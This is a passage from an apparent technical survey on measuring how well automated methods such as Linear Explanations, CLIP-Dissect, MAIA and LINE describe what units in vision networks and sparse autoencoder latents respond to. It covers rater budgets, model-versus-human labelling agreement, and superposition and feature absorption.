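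One could also use 540 ratings to rate 540 images once or 60 images nine times. To choose between such designs, the researchers ran a test on Mechanical Turk with ten ResNet-50 units, 600 images per unit and nine raters per image, then calculated how accurate smaller studies would have been. One rating per image tended to work best on small budgets, and several on larger ones. At about $2.20 per pair, three raters per image was among the best options for both priors. The expected error was about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. With the SigLIP prior, a true correlation of 0.20 might typically come out as 0.16 or 0.24. This is imprecise for one unit, but random errors partly cancel in an average over 100 units.

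### Linear Explanations

Linear Explanations, the method that came first in the resulting study, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, developed it because most other methods explain only a unit's highest activations. To find out how much those activations matter, they set one ResNet-50 unit at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, though this was almost nine times their share of the images. The top 10% of images accounted for only 31%.

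A linear explanation predicts the activation on image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

For the imaginary pets unit from the first section, "1 × dog + 1 × cat" predicts every activation correctly, while "dog" alone has a correlation of 0.71. If the unit were three times as active for dogs as for cats, the weights could be 3 and 1. A logical formula such as "dog OR cat" cannot represent that difference.

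The method finds the weights in two steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the unit's activations from all the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. Starting from an empty explanation, try the ten available concepts with the largest weights, keep the one that most improves the prediction, and repeat. Stop after ten concepts, or earlier if another one would add too little.

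It is a reverse probe for a single unit, and its labels can come from people or from SigLIP. When SigLIP supplies the labels, the vocabulary combines the dataset's class names, Broden's labels and 6,800 English nouns. Fitting takes about four seconds per unit after SigLIP has processed the images.

One ResNet-50 unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the most strongly activating images missed the response to dog-like animals. Across the last block of that network, linear explanations based on SigLIP's labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.29 for explanations based on human labels, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. In this test, another SigLIP model judged which concepts the new images showed.

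Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activation with the one predicted from its explanation and measured how much of the network's behaviour this preserved. Scores run from 0, for always predicting the unit's average activation, to 1, for a perfect prediction. Linear explanations based on SigLIP scored 0.07 and the other methods about 0.02 or less, so even the best explanations missed most of what the units contributed.

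### Comparing five description methods

Oikarinen and colleagues used five methods to describe 100 random units from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a ViT-B-16. The methods were Linear Explanations; INVERT; CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units to words; and Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use large generative models to write descriptions. Each method could use only one description or concept per unit, so Linear Explanations could not use its weighted sums. The table shows the average correlations from *Beyond Top Activations*.

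| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It also came first in the preprint, which used only 90 images and two raters per pair. The researchers attribute this to it being the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations.

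All the scores are low. Rater errors are part of the reason, as the perfect unit showed, but many units also respond to several things. One ResNet-50 unit responded to both trains and invertebrates. A few units in the ViT-B-16 were much clearer, and their descriptions scored above 0.5. One of these units seemed to respond only to Alpine ibexes and mountain goats.

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than the simpler methods, although MAIA was by far the most expensive. Describing 100 units with MAIA cost $65 in language model fees for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the ViT-B-16. It sometimes produced the best description, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but at other times produced only "Undetermined Selectivity". Both methods rely mainly on top images, which can make their descriptions too specific. The researchers expect such methods to do better on sparse autoencoder latents,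 where the top images may be more representative.

### How much the ranking depends on SigLIP

SigLIP selected most of the images, supplied one of the priors and produced the labels on which the winning descriptions were based. SigLIP-based scores had also determined which five methods entered the human study. Oikarinen and Weng themselves had warned that the model that explains a unit and the model that evaluates the explanation should differ, because an explanation based on a misunderstanding they share would receive a high score.

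Sampling is the least worrying of these roles because the weights correct for it, but the prior is a more serious problem. If SigLIP misjudges a concept, as in the earlier example of studio backgrounds labelled "snow", it may choose the wrong description for a unit, and the prior will then favour that description against the raters' votes. Linear Explanations stayed in first place when the SigLIP prior was replaced with one from SigLIP 2, but the two models are closely related and can share such errors, so this result does little to rule the problem out.

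Linear Explanations still ranked first with the uniform prior, which removes SigLIP from the labels. Its lead over INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA remained statistically significant on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect did not (p = 0.06 on the ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the ViT-B-16). On the ViT-B-16, the lead over CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.088 with the SigLIP prior to 0.008 with the uniform prior.

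A more accurate prior would also widen real gaps, because noise lowers the scores of good descriptions more than those of bad ones. The results partly fit this explanation. On the ResNet-50, switching to the SigLIP prior raised Linear Explanations' score by 43% and INVERT's by 51%, even though INVERT's descriptions come from human labels. The data can't separate the two effects.

The human study left out the version of Linear Explanations based on human labels, which would have been a useful comparison. In the automated scores on the *Beyond Top Activations* page, that version scored 0.179 on the ResNet-50, below CLIP-Dissect (0.190) and INVERT (0.187), while the SigLIP version scored 0.241. The SigLIP version also had a much larger vocabulary, so its higher score may come from better available words, agreement with the judge, or both.

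Another experiment in the study tested the descriptions without raters or SigLIP. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well that unit detected the class. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets: 0.787 on CIFAR10, 0.746 on CIFAR100 and 0.727 on Places365, where CLIP-Dissect scored 0.726. Overall, the evidence that Linear Explanations beats the other three methods is fairly good, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect remains uncertain.

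### Raters who make the same mistakes

The workers agreed only moderately in the ten-unit test, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was lower in the main study, at 0.27 for the ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the ViT-B-16. Some of the drop may come from vague or badly fitting descriptions, so errors in the main study may be higher than the 20–25% expected from the ten-unit test.

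If raters err independently 23% of the time, kappa cannot exceed $(1 - 2 \times 0.23)^2 \approx 0.29$, which is lower than even 0.40. The workers must therefore have given some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because certain images were ambiguous or ImageNet's own label was wrong.

The researchers also tried a model in which each image has its own error rate, drawn from a Beta(0.75, 2.5) distribution that they fitted to the ratings. Its average is again 23%, but it implies a correlation of $1/(0.75 + 2.5 + 1) \approx 0.24$ between two raters' errors on the same image. If errors have a correlation $r$, averaging $n$ raters reduces noise as much as

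$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent raters would. Three raters are then worth about two, and nine are worth about three. The more realistic model gave slightly worse estimates than the simple one in practice, so the researchers kept the simple one, but its probabilities are probably too confident when all the votes agree.

Panels of language models have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) attributes the panels' limits to correlated errors rather than to the rule for combining votes.

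Research on other rating tasks suggests that three raters may be too few. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or more raters per item. They simulated thousands of combinations, based on five real datasets on topics such as toxic language and chatbot safety. According to The Decoder, they found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models.

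*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports even higher numbers after accounting for the same person rating many items. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

These numbers don't transfer directly to concept labels. People can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a majority label hides how divided the raters were. There is usually a right answer to whether a photograph shows a dog, so fewer raters should suffice. Concepts such as "rufous belly" or "enclosed area" are less clear-cut than "dog" but less subjective than offensiveness.

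### Paying for better raters

Collecting more votes does not help if none of the raters know the subject. The workers were based in the United States and had at least a 98% approval rate on more than 10,000 earlier tasks, but that doesn't mean they could tell an ibex from other wild goats. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that using non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise. A correct "Alpine ibex" can score lower than a vaguer "goat" because raters label goats more reliably. Testing descriptions of medical scans or bird species may therefore require specialists.

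More careful raters would also help with ordinary concepts. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the ten test units, and their kappa was 0.77. Under the simple error model, that corresponds to an error rate of at most 6%, not counting errors they shared. A majority of three crowd workers would be wrong 13% of the time, even if their errors were independent. At the same speed and fee, one rater paid $36 an hour would cost as much as three workers paid $12 each, and might well be more accurate. Specialists can cost far more than that and may need more than a second per image.

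Researchers with little money can use SigLIP's labels without human ratings. In the ten-unit test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as the hybrid method with 100 ratings per pair, or purely human labels with 800. The hybrid did best between roughly 100 and 1,000 ratings per pair. Above that, which costs more than $4 per pair, purely human labels did best. The test used unambiguous ImageNet classes, most of which SigLIP probably recognises well. For concepts that SigLIP recognises poorly, human ratings should become worthwhile at a lower budget.

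## Replacing human labels with models

Even with the savings described in the previous section, human ratings cost between $0.72 and $2.16 per description, depending on how many images and raters a study uses. Researchers now often use models to decide which images show a concept, to write the descriptions, and to make the images that test them. This costs less, but the models' mistakes affect the measurement.

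### Filling in the concept vector

An image-text model can fill in a concept vector without annotators. Oikarinen and Weng built CLIP-Dissect on this idea in 2023. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Describe-and-Dissect*, outline the procedure:

1. Run every image in the probing dataset and every word in a chosen vocabulary through CLIP.
2. Compute the similarity between each image and each word. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word, and each column serves as a concept vector.
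3. Run the same images through the network under study to get a unit's activation vector.
4. Compare the activation vector with every column and keep the word that matches best.

With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and CLIP-Dissect's default list of 20,000 common English words, the table of image-word pairs has a billion entries. One human rating per entry would cost $4 million at the Mechanical Turk rate of 0.4 cents. CLIP has to process each image and each word only once, and the same table works for every unit in every network.

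The usual way to compare columns in step 4 is a version of weighted pointwise mutual information,

$$\log p(t \mid E) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $E$ stands for the images that activate the unit most, $p(t \mid E)$ is how probable the word $t$ is for those images, and $p(t)$ is how probable it is across the whole dataset. The second term penalises words that fit almost everything. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.4 on the top images and 0.2 overall, while "dog" has 0.3 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 0$, "animal" wins. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for "animal" and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for "dog". The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects how specific the labels are, whatever the unit responds to.

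CLIP-Dissect can only label a unit with words from its vocabulary, and it ignores where in the image the unit is active. Sometimes its label has no visible connection to the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a ResNet-101 unit that responds to green courts. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "miniature schnauzer", although generated pictures of that dog breed did not activate the unit at all.

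The labels' accuracy is also limited by how well the image-text model recognizes the concept, which varied widely for SigLIP in the previous section's sampling test.

Multimodal language models can also label images by answering questions about them. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-5-nano lists ten words for what is visible in each image. The pipeline pools these words into a vocabulary and then checks whether each word applies to each image. This avoids a fixed word list, but the vocabulary omits any concept the model never mentions.

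### Writing the description

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to generate descriptions instead of choosing them from a list. They collected crowd workers' descriptions of about 20,000 units and trained a small language network to produce similar phrases from a unit's 15 top images. MILAN searches for the description with the highest mutual information score, using the formula above.

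According to Bai and colleagues, MILAN often performs poorly on units unlike those it was trained on. In an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, which used SigLIP's labels, it came last of eight methods on both networks, with an average correlation of 0.09 on a ResNet-50 and 0.02 on a vision transformer. However, the transformer's units lack the activation maps that MILAN was designed to use.

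Similarity to the human descriptions is not a usable measure of a method's quality. Bai and colleagues wanted to score each method by how similar its text was to what people had written, but they found that labeling every unit "depictions" scored higher than every real method. They suspect the annotators disagreed too much. If one person writes "dog faces" and another writes "brown fur" for the same unit, a precise description can match only one of them, while a vague word is moderately close to both.

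Describe-and-Dissect needs no training. It adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, and an image captioning model describes each of the images that activate a unit most strongly. GPT-3.5 then summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate concepts. An image generator draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the unit. The candidate whose pictures rank highest becomes the description.

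The last step can correct mistakes in labels based on captions alone. For example, if a unit responds to water and its top images all show sharks, the captions will mention sharks, but pictures of empty sea will also activate the unit. The step can correct this mistake only if "water" is among the five candidates.

The correct names for a ResNet-50's output units are known because each unit corresponds to a class. Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions of these units were closer to the class names than MILAN's, with an average text similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.28. However, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINE* that crops often mislead the captioning model and lead to overly broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

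Some researchers don't check the labels against new images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to name each latent from its top 25 images. A better language model may summarise those images more accurately, but they don't show how the latent responds to other images.

MAIA uses a multimodal language model as an agent that can look at top images, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response before it settles on a description. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $65 to $116 per 100 units to run it. At that rate, describing the 7,680 latents of one of Colin and colleagues' sparse autoencoders would cost about $5,000 to $9,000. These prices are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and include second attempts for units that got no description the first time. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried three open-weight models from that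 period, but these could not reliably write the code that MAIA needs to run its experiments.

### Improving a description step by step

LINE also runs experiments on a unit, but with a fixed routine and a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The language model never sees an image. It works from a scoreboard of concepts and their scores:

1. Start with ten ImageNet classes, the five that activate the unit most and five random ones.
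2. Ask the language model for a new concept that builds on the highest-scoring ones.
3. Generate five pictures of the new concept and record the unit's average activation on them as its score.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard and return to step 2, ten times in total.
5. Ask for one broader concept that summarises the top three, score it in the same way, and return the highest-scoring concept overall.

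Zaigrajew and colleagues show the process for a unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes.

| Concept | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pool table | starting list | 0.88 |
| dumbbell | starting list | 0.72 |
| flat surface | round 2 | 0.11 |
| weightlifting | round 3 | 1.46 |
| weight bar | round 10 | 0.64 |
| table-based exercise | summary | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is not an ImageNet class, so a method restricted to those classes could not have found it. On average, the language model proposed the winning concept for 25% of units.

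After round 3, the search stayed with weights and gym equipment and did not follow up on the pool table's high score. The unit may respond to two different things, and the final label covers only one. The search can also fail if the starting list contains nothing related to what the unit responds to. LINE had trouble with a feature that responded to graduation attire because none of the ImageNet classes was related to it.

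In a timing test on an H100 graphics processor, 50 ResNet-50 units took 7.2 hours, and 88% of that time was spent generating pictures. All 2,048 units would take about 295 hours. If an hour on the processor costs $2.50, each unit costs 36 cents, roughly half of MAIA's lower price.

### Comparing with images that don't activate the unit

A language model shown only a unit's top images cannot separate things that usually appear together. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats like to sit in them. For each top image, they add a contrastive example, which is the most similar image according to CLIP among those that activate the unit less than average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat without a carton.

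They used these examples in two ways. First, they showed a multimodal language model a grid of nine top images and a grid of nine contrastive ones, and asked for three concepts present only in the first grid. For 200 latents, 529 of the 600 labels were different, compared with 390 when they showed the model only top images. With the largest version of one of the models, the labels' correlation with the latents' activity rose by more than 18%.

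Second, they changed how CLIP chooses among candidate labels. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, subtracts from each top image's embedding the part it shares with its contrastive example:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle \, \phi(x^-).$$

Here $\phi$ is CLIP's embedding, scaled to length 1, $x^+$ is the top image, $x^-$ is the contrastive one, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. The method averages the results over all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose embedding fits this average best.

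Suppose one direction of the embedding space stands for "spider" and another, at right angles to it, for "web". A top image showing both has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and its contrastive example, a spider without a web, has (1, 0).

| $\gamma$ | Adjusted embedding | Score for "spider" | Score for "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |

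The label is "spider" without subtraction and "web" with $\gamma = 0.5$ or more. The researchers found a latent like this. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", while theirs labelled it "spider web". One of its top images showed a web with no spider in it.

Subtracting too much can remove the concept itself. For a latent that responds to elephants, the contrastive examples were other animals in similar landscapes. With $\gamma = 1$, the method removed most of what elephants share with other animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant". The researchers have no general rule for setting $\gamma$.

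Generated pictures of this method's labels activated units on average 6% more than those of CLIP-Dissect's labels and 11% more than those of Linear Explanations' labels. But Linear Explanations had a higher average correlation with activity on real photographs (0.276 against 0.242, with SigLIP as the judge). The better method therefore depends on whether the label should name what activates the unit most or describe its whole range of activity.

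### Generating the test images

If no dataset has labels for a concept, an image generator can produce pictures of it. CoSy, a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this method to score an existing description of a unit. It generates pictures from the description, runs the network on them and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

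CoSy has two scores. One is the AUC that INVERT also uses, here comparing generated pictures with control photographs. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD), divided by the spread of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\mu(A_t) - \mu(A_0)}{\sigma(A_0)}.$$

$A_t$ are the activations on pictures of concept $t$, $A_0$ are the activations on the control photographs, $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the controls average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, pictures of sharks average 0.7 and pictures of fish average 0.5, the MAD is 5 for "shark" and 3 for "fish". The AUC may be 1 for both, because it reaches its maximum once every generated picture has a higher activation than every control.

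Both scores measure how strongly a concept activates the unit, not how much of the unit's activity the concept explains, so "dog" would score as well as "pet" for the imaginary unit that responds to pets. Neither score passes both the missing-label and extra-label tests described earlier.

Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations on real photographs, using SigLIP's labels. The table shows averages over 100 units from each of six networks.

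| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with another image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

The correlations are far lower than Oikarinen and colleagues found with a similar test, so they are useful only for comparing methods within the table. A software bug also lowered Describe-and-Dissect's results on two of the networks.

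LINE leads on all three measures, but its advantage over Describe-and-Dissect is much smaller on correlation than on AUC. The ten rounds of search raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the best ImageNet class from the starting vocabulary had a higher correlation than the final label. The search mostly found concepts that activate the units more strongly, which raises LINE's own score, but they don't describe the units' overall behaviour much better.

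Generated pictures are also a poor test of a description if the generator cannot draw the concept. In the weightlifting example, the language model proposed "weighted axis", an abstract phrase that the image generator could not turn into suitable pictures. An accurate description can then score low because the pictures are bad.

Image generators can also edit photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a model to remove the object named in a unit's label and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. When it removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding unit's activation fell almost to zero. This is better evidence than a match with top images, because the surroundings stay the same. But someone still has to check the edited images, because the editor sometimes left the object in place, changed something else, or altered the image's resolution, which can lower activations by itself.

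### How often models and people agree

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with human annotators. The researchers strengthened or suppressed internal features of an image generator, FLUX.1, and checked how the pictures changed. In five experiments, three annotators judged each pair of pictures without knowing what the researchers had changed. The vision-language model then answered the same questions.

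| What the rater had to judge | Model agrees with an annotator | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat has disappeared | 93% | 90% |
| Whether a cat has appeared or disappeared | 87% | 85% |
| Which meaning of an ambiguous word the picture shows | 83% | 87% |
| Where a red object has moved | 72% | 74% |
| Whether an object is still a baseball bat | 49% | 79% |

In four of the experiments, the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The exception involved a borderline concept. The annotators no longer recognised a baseball bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. As a result, the measured success rate of one intervention fell from 87.5% to 37.5%.

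A model's labels can also agree with human labels on most images and still lead to a different conclusion. Another experiment compared two ways of choosing features to change an object's colour. According to the human labels, one method destroyed the object 7.9 percentage points less often than the other. The model's labels agreed with the human labels on 88% of the pictures, but with them the difference was only 2.5 points and no longer statistically significant. This can happen when a model misses many of the destroyed objects. For example, a model that recognises 35% of the destroyed objects and wrongly flags 3% of the intact ones shrinks any difference to 32% of its true size (35% minus 3%), so 7.9 points become 2.5. It would still be right about 86% of the time because most objects are intact.

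Only one person labelled this experiment, so the model may have been right where the two disagreed. The disagreement matters because the researchers used the model as the only rater when they repeated the colour experiment on two other image generators.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model and human participants gave similar autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a description predicts the activations of a sparse autoencoder latent. The comparison covered only two latents, and the participants disagreed considerably with one another.

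### Which mistakes the best models make

Better models should make better annotators, but visual perception remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects were another common cause. More reasoning time helped little with vision. For one version of Gemini 4, it raised the share of groups of related questions that the model reliably solved by only 3 percentage points in vision, compared with 42 in mathematics.

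*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of 24 models, likewise attributes 53% of failures to perception. In a fifth of all failures, the model misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. Errors of this kind would put a wrong entry in a concept vector.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *HumanSightBench*. The best model solved 69% of the questions about colour and 67% of those about states and attributes, even though it needed only one correct answer in three tries. The scores are low by design, because the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so neither benchmark measures how often a model would mislabel an ordinary photograph.

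People make mistakes on such questions too. In Kelly and colleagues' study, individual human raters correctly answered 91% of the benchmark's original questions, even after the researchers had dropped those that more than one of four raters got wrong. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about spatial relations such as left and right, compared with 87% for the human participants, although the model and the participants saw different subsets of questions.

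Humans and models tend to fail on different types of question. Across 19 types, Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People were worst at logical deduction, while models had particular trouble counting objects and reading text in images. This favours combining human and model labels, as the Bayesian method in the previous section does, because one can correct mistakes the other makes.

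### When the judge shares the mistake

Errors are hardest to notice when the same model or closely related models write the description, label the images and calculate the score. Suppose a unit responds to spider webs. Of 100 images, 10 show a spider in a web, 10 a web alone, 10 a spider alone and 70 neither, so the unit is active on 20. With correct labels, the unit's activity has a correlation of 1 with "web" and 0.38 with "spider".

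Now suppose an image-text model was trained on captions that nearly always mention spiders and webs together, and it gives both labels to any image that shows either. "Spider" and "web" then both score 0.76, so the test no longer distinguishes them. The wrong description, "spider", scores twice as high as it should, and the right one scores too low. If the same model also wrote the description, it may well have produced "spider". Using more images would not help, since the model would make the same mistake on all of them.

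The previous section's ranking of methods raised this concern about SigLIP. Image generators cause a similar problem, because LINE chooses concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy then scores them with pictures from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell by 0.02, compared with its original lead of 0.11 over CLIP-Dissect. Sharing a generator therefore explains only a small part of the lead. The experiment doesn't rule out that all generated pictures share something that real photographs lack, so the correlation on photographs matters.

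Choosing a judge from another company has limited benefit. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the causes of errors made by the models they tested, which included Claude itself. Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the tested models, gave the same cause in 84% of cases. This agreement makes a bias specific to Claude less likely, but both judges could be wrong in the same way.

Their other results suggest that shared errors are common. The benchmark groups its questions into sets of four close variants. Among sets in which at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on variants at random. In one set, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed on the same variant.

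A more reliable check is to have people label a random sample of the images and repeat the comparison between methods using those labels. The sample must include images that the model marked as not showing the concept, since otherwise the check would not find objects the model missed. Output units can also be used as a check because their concepts are known.

### Skin lesions and other specialist images

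General models are less reliable on specialist images, and only an expert can notice their mistakes. Bouanani and colleagues tested contrastive examples on a sparse autoencoder trained on a model for detecting skin cancer. The language models they had used for photographs produced generic labels instead of medical ones, so they switched to GPT-5.2. They had no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so they could not run tests with generated images. They used DermLIP, an image-text model trained for dermatology, as the judge.

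The table shows the average correlation between DermLIP's labels and the activity of 64 latents.

| Method | Eight diagnoses only | With GPT-5.2's labels from top images | With its labels from contrastive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

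Every method scored best with labels from contrastive pairs. The new method scored highest, at 0.253, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is about one standard error (0.02), so the data don't show which of the two is better.

Full subtraction worked badly because skin images are so similar. The average similarity between top images and their contrastive examples was 0.96, so subtracting what they shared removed much of the useful information as well. The comparison did help with one latent, which several methods labelled "trichoscopic close-up" after the way the pictures had been taken. The contrastive images had been taken in the same way, and the new method labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

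No dermatologist checked any of these labels, and the researchers say that experts are needed to judge whether the labels are useful in practice. A small check would be feasible. If a dermatologist rated 180 images for each of the 64 latents at five seconds per image, testing one description per latent would take 16 hours. Testing all twelve combinations in the table would take up to 192 hours, and adding a second expert to measure disagreement would double the time.

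## Matching sparse autoencoder features to annotated concepts

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on a network's representations, without human labels, so there is no guarantee that each latent responds to a single thing that people can name.

### Why a neuron can respond to several things

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a neuron in CLIP for which the images that activate it most strongly include both mobile phones and rulers. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*).

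Two neurons can encode three concepts, for example with "dog" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "wheel" at (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is then active for both dogs and wheels. If an image shows only one of the three concepts, the two activations still identify it. But a dog on grass gives (1, 1), which is indistinguishable from a strong activation of "wheel". Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for many almost perpendicular directions, so such confusions are milder.

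### The two equations

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (f(x) - b)\big), \qquad \hat f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b$ from the representation $f(x)$ and computes one weighted sum per latent. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent, multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds them up to rebuild the representation. Training minimises

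$$\lVert f(x) - \hat f(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S(z)$ penalises activity, for example by adding up all the activations.

In the toy example, a dictionary with all three directions can reconstruct the wheel exactly as either 0.71 "dog" plus 0.71 "grass" or 1 "wheel". The penalty is lower for "wheel" because its activation is 1, while the other two add up to 1.41. The penalty is also lower for "wheel" when the input is the dog on grass (1.41 against 2), although the correct reconstruction there is "dog" plus "grass".

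The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations for each image, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of images. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of latents must rebuild the representation on its own and later groups add detail.

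### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-trained dictionary may not have one latent per concept. In feature splitting, a concept that has a single latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. In language models, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, since both latents are easy to understand.

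Absorption is harder to notice. One latent seemed to detect words that start with "s" (F1 score 0.81), but it was inactive on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with s" direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the word.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "bird" and "flamingo" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every flamingo is a bird. With one latent for each direction, a flamingo needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the flamingo latent instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the same vector, and the bird latent can stay at zero. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with this structure. The general feature was present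 in 25% of inputs, and the specific feature accompanied it in 5% of inputs and never appeared alone. The general feature's latent learned to activate only when the specific feature was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general feature.

Researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. There is less evidence from vision models. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports some latents with no clear pattern and suggests absorption as a possible cause. It also describes near-duplicate latents for "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl".

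### Matching a concept to a group of latents

Klotz and colleagues designed their matching method with these failures in mind. They trained the four variants above on CLIP and DINOv2 representations of the images in CUB and COCO, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. Most of the autoencoders had 32 latents active per image, which is about how many attributes a CUB photograph has. They then set every nonzero activation to 1 and compared the resulting binary vectors with the concept vectors.

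The simplest comparison picks the latent with the highest F1 score for each concept. Klotz and colleagues treat the labels as the ground truth, so they define precision as the share of images activating the latent that show the concept. This swaps precision and recall relative to Oikarinen and colleagues' definitions but leaves F1 unchanged.

One latent per concept is too strict if concepts split, so their main method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a small group:

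1. Score every latent against the concept and pick the best one.
2. Remove the images that this latent covers from the list of images still to be explained.
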